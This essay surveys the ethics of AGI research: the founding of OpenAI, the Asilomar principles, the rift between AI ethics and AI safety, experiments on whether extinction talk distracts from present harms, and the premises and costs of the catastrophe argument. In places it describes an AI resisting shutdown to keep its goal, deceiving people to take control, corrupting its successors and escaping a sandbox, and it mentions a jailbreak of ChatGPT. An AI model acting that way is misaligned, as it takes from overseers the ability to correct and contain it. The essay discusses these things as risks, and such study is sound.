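In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit or damage society. They concluded that when such AI came within reach, a leading research institution should be ready to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution. Backers committed $1 billion, a hundred times what Musk had given for the safety grants, although the founders expected to spend a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The same worry thus led some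 people to study safety and others to build the technology. In the text of the announcement that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI said it believed AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends with "as possible".

### The Asilomar principles and the guidelines that followed

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar. More than 100 people took part and drew up 23 principles for AI, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The principles cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. greentfrapp (2019), in *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles*, attributes their long-term outlook to the institute's founding concern with existential risk.

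Under the first principle, researchers should aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Others commit developers to cooperating to avoid cutting corners on safety, and to planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. The last would permit superintelligence only if it served ethical ideals that most people share and benefited humanity as a whole. The signatories therefore set conditions on building superintelligence without asking whether anyone should build it, and they created no body to check that laboratories met those conditions.

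In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) pointed out that the two Asilomar principles on transparency covered only why AI had caused harm and how AI decisions in court were explained. He thought the public also needed to know what advanced systems were for and how they pursued it, because many of their actions would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. The principles nevertheless remained a reference point. After the release of ChatGPT, California's legislature considered a measure to endorse all 23, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

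Besides the Asilomar list, governments, professional associations and companies published many reports and guidelines on AI between 2016 and 2019. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out a 2019 European Union document that sets seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. An inspector could apply all seven to a program that sorts job applications, but they are much less help in deciding whether a company should try to build a machine more capable than people. The oversight requirement does bear on that decision, since people would lose oversight of a machine they could not control.

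The philosopher Vincent Müller, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, doubted how much the guidelines would achieve. He warned of "ethics washing", in which organisations talk about ethics to protect their image but carry on as before. Although he had signed the 2015 letter, he put superintelligence last of ten themes, after themes such as privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias and employment. He wrote that in the literature on existential risk it "does not really matter" whether the catastrophe comes in 30, 300 or 3,000 years, and that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind the idea of superintelligence in detail. Still, he thought the risk worth discussing even if its probability was very low, because people who find the arguments against it compelling may be wrong.

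### Two communities

In 2016 people still discussed superintelligence and present harms together. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016), a report on a conference at New York University, covers Bostrom's paperclip machine, racist and sexist software, and a possible arms race without treating them as rival subjects. Bostrom did give a reason there for putting some dangers first. He said he worried about the mistakes people can make only once, not the ones they can fix later.

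By 2022, AI ethics and AI safety had separate communities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recounts a joke by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that he had until recently thought the two terms meant the same thing, but then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, thinks the joke overstates the hostility and describes the difference as one of emphasis. People in AI safety concentrate on what happens when AI becomes capable enough to take control from humanity, while people in AI ethics focus on problems with present technology, including biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use.

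Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI safety and AI ethics research run on largely parallel tracks. According to their figures, as reported in bradleclerc's *Closing the Gap*, 83.1% of collaboration stays within one community, and 5% of the papers account for 85% of the links between the two. Without the top 1% of the authors who connect them, the links would disappear completely. If the communities were the same size and researchers chose their collaborators at random, only about half of collaboration would stay within one community. But specialists in any subject tend to work with one another, so the separation is not evidence of a feud.

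*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways people deal with the tension: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The collaboration figures fit disengagement or coexistence at least as well as confrontation. Confrontation is easier to see in newspapers and on social media, where much of it concerns a single accusation.

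### The charge of distraction

Critics say that talk of AGI draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Researchers, journalists and legislators have limited time and money. If a parliamentary committee spends its hearings on machines that might exist one day, it has less time for someone who lost a job offer because of a biased hiring program. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* expressed this worry before ChatGPT existed.

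The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms became common in 2023, after two widely publicised open letters on the dangers of advanced AI. The editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

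Some critics add that fears about hypothetical future AI suit technology companies, because regulators occupied with them may leave present products alone. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) name the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell among those who call these fears a distraction, but they also name Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. Clegg's example complicates the point about motives, because a company building powerful AI can also benefit if people dismiss fears about it.

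Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Even when Hinton called the threat from digital intelligence more serious than bias and discrimination, he said in the same sentence that people need to confront those harms urgently. This asymmetry means less than Häggström suggests, because a group that believes it is losing money and attention has more reason to complain than a group that is gaining them.

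His better argument is that attention to AI can grow, so articles on extinction need not replace articles on other AI topics. Fear of extinction might make editors and funders more interested in AI as a whole, and some of that interest could reach AI ethics. Whether this fear brings AI ethics more attention than it takes away is a factual question, and most of the people who made or denied the accusation in 2023 offered no evidence.

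Häggström also thinks that the distraction argument depends on whether the risk is real. If Whittaker is right that it is a ghost story, people should spend their time on something else, even if the story takes nothing away from AI ethics. If the risk is real, working on it is worthwhile even if that takes something away from other causes. This is persuasive, but the evidence on crowding out still matters because a real risk can receive too much attention.

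Häggström is less convincing when he speculates about his opponents' psychology. He suggests that people used to analysing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. One could just as easily speculate that well-paid researchers worry about extinction because biased software seldom harms them, and neither guess is evidence of how large the risk is.

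### Does talk of extinction make people care less about present harms?

Häggström cites two early attempts to find out. In the first, Erich Grunewald examined what happened to AI ethics after fears about existential risk filled the news in the spring of 2023. Google searches for prominent AI ethicists and their organisations were generally at least as common as before. The ethicists gained Twitter followers at least as fast, and large foundations kept funding their work. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms.

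Grunewald also modelled the search data, allowing for interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, but with a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The weakness of all these indicators is that ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI, so AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald noted that three of the four roundtables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which also supports the critics.

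The second attempt was an experiment by Daniel Friedrich with 82 respondents. Those who first answered questions about AI safety then expressed more support for policies against AI bias. Concern about the two subjects was also modestly correlated across respondents (0.28). In the abstract, which BlueDot published, Friedrich concludes that AI safety and AI ethics seem like "memetic allies, rather than rivals". But the respondents were students, and there were too few of them to support firm conclusions.

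Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran a far larger test, with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They showed some participants five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines so that all were in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

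The headlines about existential threats worked, in the sense that they made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently change what people thought of immediate harms:

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Effect of headlines about existential threats | After correction for testing many hypotheses |
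|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, first experiment (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Significant |
| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (1 to 5) | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Their impact, second experiment (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Just short of significant (p = 0.051) |
| Their impact, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.11 | Not significant |
| Their likelihood, second experiment (1 to 10) | +0.36 | Not significant |
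| Their likelihood, third experiment (1 to 10) | +0.07 | Not significant |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about biased algorithms. They are weaker evidence about money and legislation, because a government choosing the topics of a summit has to leave something out, while a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly. The participants also answered after seeing a handful of headlines, not after years of coverage.

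Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least. If that is right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

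### Gebru and Torres on the ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, raise a more fundamental objection than distraction. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they attribute the fact that so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal to the overlapping movements that make up the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, while longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

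On this view, AI safety is part of the problem. Häggström reports that Torres groups safety researchers with the "accelerationists", who want to develop AI as fast as possible, because both groups come from the same movements and ultimately want superintelligence. Torres expects the safety researchers to join the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Solving alignment would not reassure Torres, who regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project.

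Häggström calls much of this "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton deceptively by cutting off his words about the urgency of confronting bias. He sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against the accelerationists, since both want developers to be cautious. But he concedes that Torres has some evidence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction but kept racing, and until about 2022 many safety researchers avoided talking about slowing down for fear of sounding like Luddites.

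A machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous even if every warning about it came from an objectionable intellectual tradition. That tradition matters more for deciding whom to trust. If the people who will judge when AGI is safe enough also long for the future they expect it to bring, others have reason to want a different judge. As for Torres's prediction, the Future of Life Institute asked in 2015 for research to make AI beneficial, and ten years later it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which doesn't look like joining the race. However, the institute would let the prohibition end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so Torres could reply that it has only postponed the goal.

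Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. Engineers can test a system only if they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions, and nobody can specify this for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for specific tasks rather than AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had started from nearly the same observation when they contrasted AGI with a toaster, but they concluded that engineers must learn to verify what an AGI is trying to do. The two pairs disagree partly over whether anyone can learn to do that in time. If nobody can, Gebru and Torres have the stronger position, whether or not their historical argument is right.

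### Why "long-term" no longer fits

Many writers have described the split as one between short-term and long-term problems. In *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?*, Müller (2025) argues that the choice between them is a false dilemma, because any rational agent considers both. People would have to favour one side only if they were in a very unusual situation, which he calls an "ethical singularity". The one serious argument that they are in such a situation rests on the premises that the longer term will be significantly different ethically and that this demands a kind of "ethical fanaticism". He finds little support for either premise.

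Philosophers usually call a view fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs any ordinary good. Suppose the future could contain ten million billion people. Raising the chance that they will exist by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives in expectation, more than a programme certain to save a million people today. Most people would find that hard to accept, but Müller recommends going back to the normal balance of expected utility, which produces this result when the numbers are large enough. To avoid it, he needs a further reason to disregard tiny probabilities, or to give less weight to people who may never exist.

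Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5% if AI reached human-level intelligence. That probability is not tiny, so someone who accepts it can want a great deal of work on the problem without being a fanatic or caring about the distant future at all. Häggström still thinks the longtermist case for AI safety is valid, but in public he now prefers to tell people that they and their families could die within years. Müller concludes that people should work on problems in all time horizons at once, but they would still have to decide how much to devote to each.

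Expected dates for human-level AI have moved much closer since 2015, when most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico guessed that it would come before 2060. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were under ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the label "long-term" because it is confusing when applied to something that many leading experts think may happen this decade. The following year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warned of catastrophe within about a decade. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sets out to rebut them, though the dispute now concerns the next ten years rather than the next three thousand.

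In 2026 loss of control also became a practical problem for companies. On 1 August a Future of Life Institute newsletter headed "The most urgent warning shot yet" covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI. In September OpenAI paused training after an agent escaped from its sandbox. Neither event was a catastrophe or shows that one is coming soon. But a failure to contain an AI agent is a present harm or a near miss, so people who study accountability have as much reason to investigate it as people who fear superintelligence. "Short-term" is also a poor label for the concerns of AI ethics, since bias and surveillance are likely to last as long as people use AI.

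The two communities now differ mostly in the evidence they are willing to act on. People in AI ethics can usually point to someone a system has already harmed, while people in AI safety rely more on inference from trends, experiments and arguments about what a much more capable system would do. The two kinds of concern can have the same cause, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in December 2022, after users had tricked the new ChatGPT into producing racist slurs and instructions for making drugs. He wrote that whether people feared racist software or murderous robots, their problem was that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". The Future of Life Institute, which began with existential risk, now works on both kinds of concern. In March 2026 it partnered with Florida's state agencies on a project about dangerous companion chatbots. The project will train crisis counsellors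 and give residents a form for reporting harm.

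## Does the risk of catastrophe make the research wrong?

The best-known moral objection to AGI research is that it could end in catastrophe for everyone. The objection has four premises:

1. People can build machines far more capable than themselves, and may do so soon.
2. Unless developers learn to prevent it, these machines may have goals very different from human ones.
3. Machines with such goals would take control away from people, and might kill them all.
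4. It is wrong to run such a risk knowingly.

It follows that developers should not build such machines until they know how to give them acceptable goals. So the argument does not rule out AGI forever. It also does not require certainty about any premise. Someone might think the first premise is 80% likely, the second 50% likely if the first is true, and the third 25% likely if both are true. That person would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe.

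### Can people build such machines, and how quickly?

Häggström defends the first premise by pointing out that evolution has already produced human intelligence. Evolution works by crude trial and error, so it would be very surprising if the human brain were the best possible design. Engineers can imitate evolution's methods and also use the brain itself as a model. The objection that only living things can be intelligent becomes harder to maintain as machines do more of what used to require intelligence.

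The speed of improvement also matters, because people can correct their mistakes more easily if each generation of machines is only slightly more capable than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it will then improve itself explosively. In one of Bostrom's models of such explosive growth, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

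Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth. First, good ideas become harder to find. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start. Second, a single bottleneck can limit overall progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Third, growth runs into physical limits, such as the heat that chips produce and the size of atoms. Fourth, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains at tasks like chess and weather prediction. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million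 times more intelligent.

Chalmers assumed that the ability to design machines keeps pace with intelligence. He supported this by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing similar. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made.

The mathematics also counts against the most extreme scenarios. Many models assume that an AI's capability, A, grows at a rate of kAʳ, where k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is even slightly more than 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that these equations leave out an intermediate case. Capability that grows at a rate of A log A, for example, grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.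 He also discusses the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. Capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every new model takes at least a month to train, only a limited number of models can appear before any given date, however large each improvement is.

Some evidence about how self-improvement begins emerged in 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not refute Thorstad, because he accepts that research can speed up for a while, and a doubling at one company is a local observation, like Chalmers's example of Turing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its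 stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Thorstad is probably right that growth will slow eventually, but his arguments don't establish when. If it slows only after machines have become much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, the first premise is still true. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

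### Would their goals differ from ours?

The second premise relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's related instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give a machine some of the same reasons for action. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". It also has a reason to keep that goal, because it would bring less coffee if the goal changed.

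Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. People can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide to lose because the child's enjoyment matters more than winning. A machine with superhuman general intelligence should also be able to judge whether its goals are worth pursuing.

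Müller and Cannon do not think it helps to assume that the machine has only instrumental intelligence. A program that considers only moves on a Go board is no threat to humanity. To become one, it would have to think about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that can realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

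In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could indeed consider such thoughts, but that they wouldn't change its goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised a huge number of them if it did, but it would still be reasoning about how to get more paperclips. Häggström concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

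This reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, the machine can discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this a "tall order", because philosophers dispute every part of it. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even a machine that followed objective morality might not spare people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, which would give such a machine reason to turn human bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

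Häggström's reply rebuts the charge that the argument is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that real machines would resemble his example. Companies train their models on huge amounts of human writing and then reward some kinds of behaviour, rather than giving them a single final goal. This could produce several conflicting goals, or none that is stable. A system like that might revise its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström also argues that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals prioritise human welfare. That would be alarming if developers picked goals at random, but they are trying to instil goals from that fraction, so the danger depends on how reliably their training does this.

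So far nobody knows. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks AI companies have plausible plans for alignment but little evidence that the plans will work on superintelligence, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. All the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects.

### Would people lose control?

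Häggström argues that a program that can only write text would not need robots to take control, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. It is harder to show that the program could do enough damage, and Thorstad raises two difficulties. First, without an intelligence explosion, one machine is less likely to gain a decisive lead over all others, and people have more time to react. Second, extinction is very hard to cause. Even someone who set out to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it isn't enough to show that an AI could cause financial disasters or misfire weapons.

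Even without becoming explosive, self-improvement could weaken the first of these protections. Ord points out that it would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind. It could speed up the development of capabilities more than safety research or public deliberation. If each model were a much larger advance on the last, people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

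Thorstad's second difficulty is a bigger problem for the claim that everyone would die than for the claim that people would lose control. Machines would have to kill people in every remote place, or leave too few alive to recover, to cause extinction, but they would only need to stop people from taking back control to keep it permanently. A permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, though it is hard to know in advance that any loss would be permanent.

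*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that AGI would be dangerous even with the right goals, because general intelligence may itself harm a species in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After an asteroid struck the earth 66 million years ago, small animals with varied diets tended to survive, and there is no sign that cleverness helped. Among living mammals, those with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have found several ways to destroy themselves, mostly within the last century. Klotz calls this the "existential risk paradox" and thinks AGI would inherit it, because anything with general intelligence can change the world in ways it cannot fully predict.

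The evolutionary evidence is weak. Horseshoe crabs stand out because they survived, but countless other species without general intelligence died out. Humans are the only species to have had general intelligence in the relevant sense, and they are still alive. They are also the only species that might be able to deflect an asteroid. Klotz accepts that this is a fair point but considers it speculative. Long pregnancies and small litters are irrelevant to machines. Klotz himself says that survival is not the only kind of value, since intelligence also makes science, art and moral thought possible.

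But he is right that alignment would not remove every danger. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted could help that user make a pathogen. So the research could lead to catastrophe even if the second premise is false.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Early surveys of AI researchers are often quoted in this debate, usually for their median estimates of when human-level AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Thorstad reports two surveys from 2016. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent among the most-cited AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, though the answers depended somewhat on how the question was framed. Irving now thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, but allows that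 it might take 10 to 20.

In the survey that Hoes and Gilardi mention, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome such as extinction was 5%. The median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. It could have been about the same if half had answered 0% and the rest had answered 5% or more. Being good at building AI also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

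Individual researchers have given much higher figures. In a *TIME* essay, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the estimate of Anthropic's head of alignment science, and Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports those of Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The estimates concern different events and periods:

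| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 10% | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
| Häggström, 2021 | Close to Ord's | AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Superintelligence annihilates humanity |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
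| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans |

Shendruk objects that such numbers are not backed by data and make a wild claim sound scientific. Nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Each number is someone's degree of belief after weighing the arguments. The numbers also depend on what people do next, and Irving thinks actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

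However, people who call the risk negligible have no data of that kind either. Irving says he is not claiming precision and that his figure reflects how many fundamental questions remain unresolved. Read this way, the estimates are poor measurements but still useful evidence, because they show that several people who know the subject well have not found a convincing reason to dismiss the danger. These people aren't a representative sample, though, because those who fear a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one.

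The mathematician Timothy Gowers took the arguments seriously without settling on a figure for the risk. In early 2025 his main objection was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his earlier objections as the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known answers. He remains far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

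### When is it wrong to run the risk?

The fourth premise is too strong if it means that people should never knowingly risk killing others, since they do so whenever they drive. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, what people stand to gain, and whether those in danger have agreed to it.

A catastrophe would be so bad that even a small probability of it matters a lot. Gowers notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a project that raises the chance by 0.1% would cause more than eight million deaths in expectation. Both figures include only people alive today.

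Whether to count anyone else depends on why extinction would be bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and describes three positions:

- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves.
- On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what would be lost afterwards, such as future generations, art, or unfinished science.
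- On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

If a superintelligence killed everyone violently, equivalence views would imply that this was the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have more victims. On further-loss views, it would be even worse. Most pro-extinctionists would also oppose it. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks people should bring about extinction only by choosing not to have children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which wants someone to kill everyone for the sake of the environment.

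The positions lead to different judgments in less violent cases. Suppose a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, thinks there would be nothing bad about this if nobody was coerced. On further-loss views, it would be an enormous tragedy. People also mean different things by "humanity". Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the machines that replaced us, so two people can agree that humanity should survive but disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* should.

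The choice between these views matters most when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 8,000 deaths in expectation, which a large enough benefit might outweigh. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live over the next ten million years. If their absence counts as a loss, the same chance amounts to 500 million lost future lives in expectation, and hardly any benefit to people alive today could justify it. At a probability of 10%, more than 800 million people now living would die in expectation, so the argument does not depend on counting future generations. Häggström therefore denies relying on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

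The argument therefore depends less on longtermism than its critics often assume, and more on the estimated probability of catastrophe. If the true probability is one in a million, someone who counts only present people could reasonably support the research. If it is close to 10%, supporters need a benefit of comparable size, or good evidence that stopping would not reduce the danger.

Klotz would deal with the uncertainty by requiring developers to show that the risks are manageable, rather than requiring opponents to show that they are not. This is reasonable when a mistake could be irreversible, but its effect depends on the standard of proof. Nobody can prove that a machine much more capable than any existing one will be safe, so a very strict standard would be the prohibition that Klotz says he does not intend. A very lax one would let companies go ahead based on tests of weaker models.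 The argument also applies much more strongly to training a far more capable system than to studying how to control existing ones.

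## What are the moral reasons for building AGI?

Someone can accept that AGI research might end in catastrophe and still think it right if they believe going without AGI would be worse. Supporters argue that enormous numbers of people already die from causes that AGI could help prevent, so delaying it would also lead to deaths.

### What people hope to gain

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. When a cure is delayed, more families lose someone it could have saved.

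In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks superintelligence could develop treatments that reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and people who kept that risk for life would live about 1,400 more years on average. Nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human, so this is a conjecture about what much better science could do. But the medical case for AGI does not depend on reversing ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and preventing even a tenth of those deaths would save about six million people a year.

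Amodei also expects faster economic growth and a world of abundance, which would matter most to people who are now poor. It is less clear whether the wealth would reach them. Earlier inventions automated particular kinds of work, and people found other jobs. AGI could automate every kind, as *What if we just didn't build AGI?* points out, so people who live by selling their labour would need some other claim on the wealth. Growth is a reason to build AGI only to the extent that somebody arranges for them to have one.

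Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, by countering new biological weapons or helping governments avoid war. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die soon without surgery. It might still be better for the patient to wait a while for a more skilful surgeon, so the comparison doesn't settle how long people should wait for AGI.

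### Why "Astronomical Waste" favours safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) gives the largest estimate of the loss from delay. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and supposes that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each. On these figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that people delay settling those stars.

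Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, even though this argument looks like an overwhelming one for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation spread across them could last for one billion, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years.

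The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which gives weight to the interests of existing people but not to bringing more people into existence. Most people alive today will die within a few decades, so a delay of that length could deprive them of everything they might have gained. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper adopts the view throughout and works out this earlier point in detail. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes, Bostrom also noted in his 2014 book that the person-affecting view favours speed.

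### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a company could launch AGI today, with a probability p that it kills everyone. If all goes well, AGI immediately starts preventing a share f of all deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. (Bostrom's daily figure gives 62 million, or 0.76%.)

Let p be 10% and f be one half. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Launching now would save 30 million people in the first year if it went well, or 27 million in expectation, and waiting a year would give that up. If safety work during that year lowered p from 10% to 9.5%, it would save 0.5% of 8.2 billion people in expectation, or 41 million, so the delay would be worthwhile. If the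 work lowered p only to 9.8%, it would save about 16 million, fewer than the delay would lose.

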